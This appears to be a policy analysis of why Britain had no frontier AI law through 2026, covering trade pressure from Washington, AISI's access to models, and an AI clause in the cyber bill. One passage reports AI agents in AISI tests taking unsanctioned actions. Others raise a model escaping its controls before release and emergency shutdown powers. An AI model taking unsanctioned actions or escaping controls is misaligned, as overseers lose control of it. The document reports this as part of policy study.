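On 25 February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had tentatively restarted work on the deal. They were discussing civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion, according to Angela Christy of Reuters, which could not verify the report. Talks about the Digital Services Tax and online safety remained stalled, Kirkwood wrote. The next day the minister Kanishka Narayan still spoke to MPs of discussions on "resuming work" (Parallel Parliament). In his April answer he did not use that phrase, but said that senior American officials had recently attended a quantum technology meeting in London (Parallel Parliament).

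The revival was therefore uneven. Cooperation resumed first on nuclear energy, fusion and quantum research, where neither country had a major regulatory complaint against the other. The September statement on regulating fusion followed the same pattern. The governments could revive the parts of the deal they wanted without settling their disputes over the tax or online safety.

### The tariff threats of 2026

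On 23 April, Trump returned to the digital services tax and said that the United States would probably put a tariff on British goods if Britain did not drop it, according to *Trump Threatens High Tariffs on UK Over Digital Services Tax* (Pietsch, 2026). *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), a post from the campaign group Tax Justice UK urging ministers to keep the tax, quoted him as promising "a big tariff".

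On 26 June Trump extended the threat to every country with a digital services tax and raised the proposed tariff to 100%. *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the South China Morning Post, presented this as part of a campaign against foreign efforts "to tax or regulate" American technology companies. Business groups warned that manufacturers could lose billions in a dispute over Big Tech, according to *UK firms 'bracing for change' as Trump revives tariff threat* (Koopman, 2026).

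Britain sells about £60 billion of goods a year to the United States. If a 100% tariff reduced those sales by a quarter, exporters would lose £15 billion of business. They would save on materials and find some other customers. If the net loss to the country were therefore a fifth of the lost sales, it would come to £3 billion a year. The tax raises £0.8 billion. On these rough assumptions, keeping the tax would be worthwhile financially only if ministers put the chance of the tariff below about 27%. Britain could reasonably doubt the threat, since such a large tariff would also hurt American importers, but the potential loss was large enough that even a modest chance of it mattered.

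Before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, he suggested that his government would enforce technology rules more firmly and abandon Starmer's "tech boosterism", according to Kirkwood. In August Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told *The Times* that Trump was insisting that the tax be abolished and was not bluffing about the 100% tariff. ИноСМИ's *Британия не на шутку разозлила Трампа* (2026) is a Russian translation of that interview.

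British ministers said within a day or so that they were open to discussing the tax. Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, called this a concession. It was a small one because, according to Kirkwood's summary of Politico's account, Britain would replace the tax with "a global solution" once one existed, which had been the official purpose of the tax since 2020.

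American officials had already made an international agreement less likely. In March Rebecca Burch, a US Treasury official, told a conference in Brussels that negotiators should "slow down" on taxing digital companies and that the United States would not adopt any agreement it had not consented to, according to Bloomberg's *Global Digital Tax Talks Must ‘Slow Down,’ US Official Says* (2026). Britain would drop its tax after an international agreement, but the United States, which was demanding that it do so, was in no hurry to reach one, so the dispute had no obvious end.

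### Alignment with the EU

In September Greer also complained more broadly that Britain had failed to take advantage of Brexit because it was aligning itself with EU rules and closing its market to American goods, and that it still had "pretty high tariffs", according to The Irish Times' *US says Britain not taking advantage of Brexit* (2026). He saw choosing Brussels over the United States as a problem for the trade agreement, and Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026) reported that he thought this alignment was complicating efforts to expand it. Burnham was considering closer ties with the EU at the time.

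The complaint was about goods, but it could affect AI policy. PYMNTS listed the EU's AI Act among the laws over which the Trump administration had clashed with Brussels. A British frontier law that copied the EU's definitions or tests would spare developers a second set of requirements, as Lord Vallance had hoped to do in 2025, but it would also give Greer an example of Britain following EU rules. A purely British law would avoid that charge but leave developers with two sets of requirements to meet.

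By November 2026, a proposed UK–EU "digital partnership" covered AI, and Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, reported support from industry. Closer cooperation with Brussels makes it harder to dismiss the question Lord Strasburger put to Peter Kyle in 2024, whether Americans would group Britain with the EU, even though a partnership on AI need not involve shared legislation and does not commit Britain to the AI Act.

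In late October, more than a year after signing the Technology Prosperity Deal, Britain still had the two measures that Washington most disliked, the tax and the Online Safety Act. To keep them, it had put up with interrupted cooperation and repeated threats to its exporters, and had offered to discuss the tax. Kirkwood described the deal at that time as only partly revived, with an uncertain future.

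### Trade pressure and a frontier AI law

In these reports, American officials complained about the tax, online safety, food, industrial standards and particular goods such as steel, but not about a British frontier AI law. This is weak evidence that they would tolerate such a law, because Britain had no frontier bill to oppose. The complaints also came before the British government proposed new AI powers in October 2026, so they don't show what American officials think of those powers.

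American trade pressure did not force Britain to repeal the tax or its existing online safety rules, but a new rule may be more vulnerable. Repealing the tax would leave an £800 million gap in the public finances and look like surrender, and weakening the Online Safety Act would anger parents and child protection groups. Dropping an unpublished AI bill would lose no revenue and remove no protection that voters already have. Ministers would have to defend a new law against American objections from its first day, before it had any record of preventing harm.

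In the earlier invented example, a frontier law was worth £100 million because it slightly reduced the chance of a £100 billion accident. If that were its yearly value, and Washington threatened a tariff that would cost Britain £3 billion a year, a chance of just over 3% that Trump would impose it would cancel the law's benefit. Ministers could accept a much higher risk to keep the Digital Services Tax. The 3% figure depends heavily on the assumed danger from AI, and a law that prevented a larger share of serious accidents would justify more risk.

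Ministers might defend a frontier AI law much as Britain defended the Online Safety Act. They could present testing as protection against terrorism, biological weapons and cyberattacks, threats on which American agencies already work with Britain, and ask companies to do little more than they had already promised. Such a law would be easier to defend as security policy than a tax that singles out large foreign companies.

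The deal added little to American leverage. Washington had threatened Britain over the tax since Trump's first term, and a 100% tariff would do far more damage than any delay to joint research. Once the United States had suspended cooperation, it could not threaten another suspension until the two governments revived the deal. Washington could threaten exporters with tariffs without a memorandum or investment pledges, so any reluctance this threat caused in 2026 would probably have existed without the deal.

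The clearest sign of such reluctance came shortly before Burnham took office, when British diplomats assured Trump administration officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). That assurance need not rule out a frontier AI law, particularly one that OpenAI and Anthropic supported. But if Britain later passed such a law, American officials could easily accuse it of breaking its word.

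## Fear of losing early access to new AI models

British businesses and public bodies want to use the newest American models, and AISI, the government's testing body, wants to examine them before release. Developers can withhold models from any of them, so a minister may hesitate over a binding testing law even when no investment or tariff is at stake. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the risk of losing access as his reason for rejecting such a law.

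*UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reynolds told the BBC the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no country could pass such a law alone. He thought proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he also thought dealing with AI risks was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching them disappear.

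Reynolds's remarks were about the country's access to models in general. Constantin, citing The Guardian, writes that officials had a narrower worry, that AISI could lose its early access to American tools because of a new regulator. A developer can shut out AISI and still sell its model in Britain, so the two losses would have quite different consequences.

### What early access is worth

Early access mainly gives Britain time to prepare for a new model's risks. If AISI learns three weeks before release that a model can break into software that hospitals use, officials can warn the hospitals and the developer can add safeguards before attackers get the model.

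AISI can also examine versions that customers never get. In July 2026 it ran 122 tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. The testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took the other two. Ordinary customers cannot switch off those filters, so AISI would struggle to repeat such work without the developers' help. Even if a law required a company to hand over an unfiltered model, it could not easily make the company's engineers cooperate.

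A developer that gives AISI early access gets expert testing and a chance to fix weaknesses before criminals find them. It can also tell customers that a government body has examined its model. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. A company that stopped cooperating would save some staff time and avoid the risk of an embarrassing discovery, but it would lose these benefits and annoy a government that buys its products.

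Developers can show AISI a flaw at little risk because AISI cannot punish them for it. If the finding might reach an authority that could fine the company or block a sale, its lawyers would probably advise it to share only what the law required. The Tony Blair Institute argued for similar reasons that AISI should not become a regulator, since this would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The think tank still supported a narrow frontier bill, with other authorities settling the technical details. The government had also assumed that law and cooperation could coexist. In its January 2025 reply to MPs, it proposed putting AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

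The officials reportedly feared a new regulator, so keeping AISI separate from it might not be enough. Parliament could limit what AISI passes to the regulator, perhaps to findings of serious danger. Developers would then have less reason to hide minor flaws, but the regulator would know less about the models it oversees.

### The untested releases of September 2026

AISI had trouble getting models long before anyone proposed a new regulator in 2026. Before the 2024 election, MPs on the Commons technology committee were concerned about reports in Politico that the institute could not test some models before release, despite the promises made at Bletchley Park, Computer Weekly reported. Access seems to have improved since. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving AISI recent core models before release. He also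 said that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek.

Two months later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic faced no penalty because it had broken no rule. Henry de Zoete, the head of AISI, replied that nobody outside the United States had seen the model beforehand. That suggests Anthropic had not singled out British testers, but it also means Britain was treated no better than any other foreign country, despite its long relationship with the company.

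On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The stated aim was to secure American computer systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said it had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with Narayan's evidence in July, unless earlier American reviews had ended in time for AISI to do its own tests.

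The White House soon changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) treated this as part of a softer American line on AI safety, since Trump's new AI task force had just said that developers must report security incidents. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit where King Charles had brought together ministers and technology executives. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But Stan reported that he told Bloomberg a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In a written answer on 3 December, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office said that AISI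 was still testing the most capable models before deployment.

Britain lost early access in September without having passed a law, which weakens the case that restraint protects early access. In November, MPs on the business committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access. But the same events make Reynolds's fear more credible, because they showed that a developer or the White House could shut AISI out almost overnight. Narayan regained access by persuasion, which might have been harder if Britain had been imposing duties that Washington disliked.

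A British testing law might have helped with the White House's request. A company can more easily decline a request from its own government if it has a legal obligation to another one, and Anthropic would have had to submit Mythos 5.1 or break British law. But if Washington had issued a binding order, an American company would almost certainly have obeyed it and broken the British law.

Voluntary cooperation also leaves developers free to decide what else they disclose. In autumn 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the grounds that the redacted passages could help competitors, but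 said the company greatly valued its work with AISI. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied that day and asked for a confidential copy. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

### What losing the models would cost

On the earlier estimate, if developers kept new models off the British market and so delayed all the productivity gains from AI by three months, the country would lose £3 billion to £10 billion a year. Security would also suffer. Narayan announced a task force in October to protect government computer systems, and said that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. If attackers abroad had a better model than British defenders, a law meant to make the country safer could leave it more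 exposed. This is the best argument for Reynolds's position, because it makes access to new models part of safety.

Britain had already lost access to two models in June 2026, when the American government used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful ones. The order applied to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version for general use, and covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026).

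*Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Starmer's government had lobbied the White House for an exemption. Two days later, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington's answer was "zero chance". In July the administration was still deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). By 25 July, AISI staff had access to Mythos 5 and were testing it.

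In June, Britain had no frontier AI law and had signed a technology agreement with the United States nine months earlier, but it still got no exemption from the order. The order came from American security concerns, which Britain does nothing to reduce by holding back on regulation.

A developer that withheld a model because of British law would be acting for commercial reasons, and it would lose sales. In a hypothetical case, a company earns £1 billion a year from British customers, and cooperating with a British test costs it £5 million per model. If it withholds a new model for three months, most customers stay with the old one, but a tenth switch to a competitor that accepted the test. The company loses £25 million over those three months, five times the cost of the test, and more if the customers never return.

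The company might still refuse if it expected other governments to copy Britain. If 20 countries each demanded their own £5 million test, testing each new model would cost £100 million. Giving up £25 million of British sales could then be worthwhile if it discouraged the others. Britain could reduce this incentive by accepting tests that another trusted government has already run, or by agreeing a common test with other countries.

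Anthropic would also find it awkward to withdraw from Britain over safety testing. White's letter mentions that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published five principles for AI safety legislation.

### Delayed AI products in the EU

Technology companies have delayed AI products in the EU several times. Google launched its chatbot Bard in Britain and the United States in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator had asked for more information. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, about five months after their American launch, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

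Meta went further in July 2024, saying it would not give the EU its next models that handle both images and text, because regulation there was unpredictable. The underlying dispute was over using Europeans' posts as training data. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, where data protection law was nearly identical, because it found British regulators more predictable. This suggests that a frontier AI law with a clear test and a fixed deadline would be less likely to drive a developer away than one with a vague duty that a regulator could interpret later.

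These cases make the threat of delay believable, but they involved privacy and competition rules, not compulsory safety testing. Most of the products also arrived within months. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic continued to sell new models in the EU.

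Britain has less bargaining power than the EU, with about 70 million people to the EU's 450 million, so a company would lose less business by making it wait. But avoiding legislation has not guaranteed Britain early access to products. It had no AI law in December 2024, when OpenAI launched its video generator Sora, yet OpenAI left out Britain as well as the EU, and British customers had to wait until the end of February 2025.

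### Making testing a condition of sale

According to Constantin, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who had pressed ministers on the missing bill in 2025, suggested barring the sale of untested models. Both proposals address the claim that American developers are beyond Britain's reach, since Parliament can decide what those companies may sell in Britain even though it cannot control what they build in the United States.

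Britain already requires prior approval for medicines. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out to Narayan that AI had no comparable system, in evidence published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine. He preferred to have AISI work with developers before release and to enforce existing laws afterwards, which he called "an appropriate starting position".

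A condition of sale would require a developer to give AISI or another approved tester access to a model for a set period before offering it to British customers. A weak version of the law would require only the test, while a stronger one would also let an authority refuse permission to sell the model if the results were bad. The weak version would have been enough to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, and it would carry less risk of a dispute with Washington over a British veto on an American product.

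Either version has a serious gap, because blocking sales in Britain would not stop a hacker in another country from using an untested model against a British hospital. People could also still download models that developers publish openly. The power to block sales would therefore be useful mainly as leverage to get the test done, and using it for long would mostly hurt British customers.

Parliament could reduce that harm by letting a sale go ahead if the testers missed their deadline, and by exempting British agencies that needed a model for defence. It could also suspend the duty when a foreign government had forbidden the developer to share the model. Without this exception, the White House's request in September might have kept three new models off the British market until the two governments settled their disagreement. But the exception would also let the US government easily exclude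 British testers by forbidding developers to share their models.

Security officials did not all share Reynolds's caution about testing. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called a few days earlier for testing before release to become the norm, though that would not necessarily require a law. In October the government had proposed a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Ministers who sought such a power cannot have thought that every legal duty on developers would make Britain lose early access to new models.

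### Whether the deal increased the fear

A dispute over legislation could have jeopardised the joint research and staff exchanges that the Technology Prosperity Deal planned between AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. But the deal did not promise AISI access to any models. The September request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is not responsible for the partnership under the deal's text.

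In February 2026 Lord Rook asked Narayan about rumours that Britain's eagerness for the deal was leading it to rely more on the United States and less on other countries. Narayan called the United States a key ally but listed his meetings with ministers from India, Australia, France and Norway, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Neither mentioned AISI's access to models.

The American investment did not make Britain's access more secure. The June order applied by nationality, so a British engineer could not have got around it by using a model in a British data centre. Ministers already had reason to fear losing new models before the deal, because their growth plan relied on the use of AI. The fear became more pressing in 2026 as the models grew more dangerous and Washington began to control who could use them. Both changes would probably have happened without the deal.

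## What happened to frontier AI legislation after the deal

British ministers did not introduce a frontier AI bill between September 2025 and early December 2026. But in October 2026 they added a clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect hospitals, power networks and other essential services from cyberattacks. The clause could give the government its first legal power to examine a frontier developer's models, though it falls short of the compulsory testing that Peter Kyle promised in 2024.

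### The last ten months of Starmer's government

Liz Kendall had been technology secretary for about two weeks when the two governments signed the deal. In October 2025 she announced the AI Growth Lab, a scheme to let companies try out AI products in fields such as healthcare and transport while regulators temporarily relaxed some of their rules. The scheme was compatible with a testing law for frontier models, but DSIT was evidently putting its effort into loosening rules.

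On 10 December the MP Iqbal Mohamed secured a debate on AI safety. Replying for the government, Kanishka Narayan said that "our prosperity will be led by science, technology and AI" and listed the new AI Growth Zones, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025). He was answering a question about growth from Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow science minister, so he was not giving a reason for refusing a law. The US suspended work on the deal the same week.

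Ministers were willing to legislate on narrower AI harms. In November 2025 they proposed letting approved bodies test whether models could produce images of child sexual abuse. In January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, ministers promised to ban "nudification" tools. They used the Crime and Policing Bill, already before Parliament, for both measures. The Grok dispute set Britain against one of the best-connected American technology companies while the deal was suspended, so fear of Washington did not block every new AI rule. However, these harms had identifiable victims, whereas the dangers a frontier law would address were still mostly predictions.

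Narayan defended the existing arrangements for frontier models. In evidence published by UK Parliament, he told a committee after returning from India that Britain would benefit from AI "only if people adopt it with trust", and objected to treating innovation and safety as a trade-off. In February he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI was more like the internet than a medicine.

The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include a frontier AI bill. Lord Holmes had complained about the omission in April, around the time OpenAI paused Stargate UK, so ministers had probably decided to leave the bill out before they could see what the pause would lead to. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers had introduced eight weeks after the deal, continued into the new session.

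Starmer's government had worked on compulsory pre-release testing but had not produced a bill when he left office in July. A public sign of this work came on 8 July, when Narayan told MPs that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach. Narayan was giving evidence with Kate Dearden and Blair McDougall in the hearing published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Burnham's ministers did not turn the work into a separate bill.

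### Burnham and the abolition of DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister that month and abolished DSIT. AI policy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the cyber bill to a recreated Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and science and innovation to an enlarged business department.

An expert quoted by Pinsent Masons said the change raised practical questions about continuity in the team responsible for the cyber bill, which had consultations due over the summer and an implementation timetable that already ran into 2029. A frontier AI bill was in a weaker position because it had no published text for a new team to inherit.

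The reorganisation also had advantages for supporters of a frontier AI law. DSIT had been responsible for regulating AI companies while also trying to attract their data centres. Under Burnham, AISI and the AI minister were closer to the prime minister, and another department was mainly responsible for business investment. Narayan now attended Cabinet, and Lord Vallance, the former science minister, chaired an AI taskforce that reported directly to Burnham. But a frontier bill now needed agreement between departments with different interests. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rather than Narayan, publicly rejected compulsory testing in December.

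### Statements and pledges in September and October 2026

The new government's language became firmer within weeks. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. Peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Eleven MPs had supported a similar plan to let the technology secretary switch off data centres or AI systems, but the government had not endorsed it, according to Computer Weekly.

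At the Labour conference that autumn, Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to put AI "centre stage" and develop a new global code, as Breese reported. Narayan argued against a British bill at the same conference. An international code could spare developers a separate set of British rules, but the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block or weaken it. If the government waited for the code before legislating, it would give the United States a say over when Britain legislated.

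Narayan made his next statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), in writing to Parliament on 12 October. It says that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own systems. Kyle had used much the same argument for a testing law in December 2024. Narayan, however, announced more use of AI in the government's own cyber defences, a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and research into ways for outsiders to verify a developer's claims about how it built or ran a system. He also said ministers were considering changing the cyber bill so that organisations would report "near misses" with AI.

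The statement does not mention a frontier AI bill. It attributes AISI's continued early access to models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to the government's talks with developers and Washington. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He told developers that they should not release a system if they could not control its risks, but British law did not require them to follow that advice.

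### The AI clause in the cyber bill

The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. Ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025, the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee began examining it in detail on 1 September (UK Parliament, 2025).

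For most of that time the bill was not about AI models. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* (2026) records that when MPs first debated it in January, Narayan defended limiting its scope to essential services. According to Westminster Brief, the minister who opened the Lords debate in July said the organisations newly covered would include large data centres, companies that manage big electricity flows to smart appliances, and firms that run other organisations' IT. An amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on online safety, was still trying to establish in August whether the bill covered AI products at all.

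The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and preventing repeats. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry.

Smith, an opinion writer critical of the clause, reads it much more broadly. In Smith's reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run tests themselves and penalise those that refused. If an energy company or data centre in Britain used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier.

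Suppose a British water company lets an AI agent built on an American model adjust its pumps, and the agent switches off an alarm. The water company would have to report the incident. If the government treated the developer as a critical supplier, it could ask for records from California, test the model for the same behaviour, or order the developer to test it. These powers would apply even if the developer had no British office.

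The two descriptions may both be accurate. Ministers may want the clause for investigating incidents, but its wording allows them to do more. The secondary legislation will determine how much of this wider power they can use, and Parliament can normally accept or reject such regulations but not amend them. Smith therefore had reason to complain that the government had introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which probably left a single debate on Monday 26 October as the only real chance to examine it. MPs must also approve changes the Lords make to a bill, but they usually have little time to debate them.

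Enforcement would be hardest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A hospital might use a Chinese model without the developer's knowledge. British officials could test the downloaded copy, but they could do little to make a company in Beijing answer questions or pay a fine. An American developer with thousands of British customers has much more to lose by refusing.

Smith also objected that regulation could delay Britain's access to foreign models. He cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain the 7%. The four-point difference roughly indicates how much more delay European regulation might cause, although the EU's privacy and competition rules also contribute to the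 difference.

The clause is a step towards binding frontier AI rules, but it is not a frontier AI law. Kyle's plan would have required developers to submit models that were among the most capable in the world before releasing them. The clause covers models that an essential service depends on, which are usually already on sale. The government also decides when to use the power, so a developer that receives no order may not have to do anything. The clause would not by itself have made Anthropic submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI in September.

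The clause might still reach the companies that Kyle had in mind, since hospitals, energy companies and data centres are likely to use models from all the leading developers. Once a developer counted as a critical supplier, officials might also try to examine its next model before release. Whether they could would depend on the regulations, which may not be fully in force until 2029, when the next general election is due.

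Ministers presented the clause as a cyber security measure, which made it easier to defend in Washington than a law on AI itself. The same package limits information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. American agencies could therefore benefit from what British investigators learned.

### "Guardrails for growth"

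A month after the government tabled the clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee told ministers that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee has eleven members, seven of them Labour, so it was not a report by the government's opponents. It identified ten gaps in the British system:

- no definition of the harms and levels of risk that society will accept
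- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release
- no requirement to produce evidence of safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or stop a model's deployment
- weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed
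- inadequate rules on liability and compensation
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The October clause could partly fill the gaps on access, independent checks and incident reporting, but only where an essential service is involved. It would do little about the other gaps. The lack of a definition of acceptable risk weakens any testing regime, because a regulator needs an agreed threshold to judge from a test result when to act. For instance, AISI might find that a model makes a skilled hacker twice as fast, and the regulator would have no legal standard for deciding whether that was too much.

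Even Kyle's bill might have left the gap on internal use open. Companies now use their newest models for substantial work internally before releasing them. If a model escaped its controls at that stage, a duty to test before release would come too late. The gap on irreversible release mainly concerns open-weight models, because a developer cannot delete the copies that others have downloaded.

The committee wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation that AISI's work depends on, which is a good reason to give these powers to a separate regulator, despite officials' reported worry about creating one. Beyond testing, the committee recommended combining targeted laws with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It acknowledged that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms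 outside British jurisdiction, and began collecting evidence for a convention in 2027.

The committee's economic argument starts from the OECD's estimates of AI's effect on productivity. Under these estimates, the economy would be about £120 billion to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee expects these gains only if people trust AI, and argues that good regulation would increase their trust.

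Narayan had made the first half of this argument himself. He and the committee disagree about whether trust requires a law, and there is little direct evidence on that. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people in Britain said they would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62% about two years earlier. But people who say this may already use a chatbot every day, and companies deciding whether to buy an AI system may care more about price and reliability.

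As a rough calculation, if a testing law increased trust enough to add 0.05 percentage points to growth each year, the economy would gain about £1.5 billion in the first year, £3 billion in the second and £15 billion by the tenth. On the earlier worst-case estimate, a three-month delay would cost £3 billion to £10 billion a year, so the yearly benefit would match the cost after two to seven years. A small increase in trust could justify the law economically, but a minister facing an election in 2029 might see the cost before the benefit.

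### Ministers' reasons by date

The table lists the main explanations that ministers and people around them gave for having no frontier law, including those from before the deal.

| Date | Who | Explanation or position | Investment, American alignment or access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Lord Vallance | Bespoke rules in one country make little sense for a global technology | Alignment, with both the EU and the United States |
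| 24 February 2025 | Unnamed Labour sources | Ministers wanted to align with Trump and keep Britain attractive to AI companies | Investment and American alignment |
| June 2025 | Ministers, as reported by The Guardian | A larger bill would cover copyright as well as safety | None |
| *18 September 2025* | | *The two governments sign the deal* | |
| February 2026 | Narayan | AI is like the internet; AISI can work with developers, and existing laws apply afterwards | None |
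| 8 July 2026 | Narayan | Developers are sharing models voluntarily; legislation may come later | Access, as a sign that cooperation works |
| Autumn 2026 | Narayan, in Breese | Copyright law and a lack of infrastructure already prevent frontier development in Britain | None |
| 12 October 2026 | Narayan | Changes to the cyber bill, with AISI's access secured by negotiation | Access, but not as a reason against a law |
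| 6 December 2026 | Reynolds | Britain could lose access to frontier models, and one country cannot act alone | Access |

After the deal, none of these ministers cited the £31 billion or the deal itself as a reason not to legislate. Only anonymous sources had explicitly mentioned investment and pleasing Trump, seven months before the signing. Concern about access became prominent only in 2026, after the United States had cut off some models, so it looks like a response to events and not merely a new excuse.

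The explanations changed several times while the outcome stayed the same. Ministers may have had an unstated reason, such as investment, and given whichever public argument was available. The explanations may also have shifted because the responsible ministers, the prime minister and the department all changed. Public statements alone are not enough to tell which is true.

### Other explanations for the missing bill

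Political turmoil explains much of the delay in the summer of 2026, when a new prime minister had to choose ministers, reorganise departments and decide which of his predecessor's plans to keep. But the AI bill had already missed several expected dates by then, even though Starmer had a large majority throughout. The cyber bill moved from the Commons to the Lords in the weeks before the change of leader and had its first main Lords debate on 14 July, so Parliament could still handle technology legislation during the upheaval if the government had a bill ready.

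DSIT's abolition came too late to explain the delays of 2025 or the absence of a bill from the King's Speech. It more plausibly explains why the testing work lapsed afterwards. But the cyber bill changed departments and still reached its committee stage in September as planned. Losing the department made a new frontier bill harder to produce, but ministers who considered it urgent could have assigned a team to it in the Cabinet Office.

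The copyright dispute explains a different period of the delay. It gave ministers a real reason to wait from June 2025, but a much weaker one after March 2026, when the government adopted its holding position. Ministers could then have separated copyright from safety and introduced a narrow safety bill in May. They may have feared that any AI bill would attract copyright amendments in the Lords, as the data bill had.

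Doubt about whether Britain can bind foreign developers is older than the other explanations. Vallance expressed a version of it before the deal, and Reynolds repeated it in December 2026. The October clause is strong evidence that ministers did not think the problem was insoluble, since it is meant to reach foreign companies through their British customers. A frontier law could use the same method, so the doubt is a better reason to design a law carefully than to have none.

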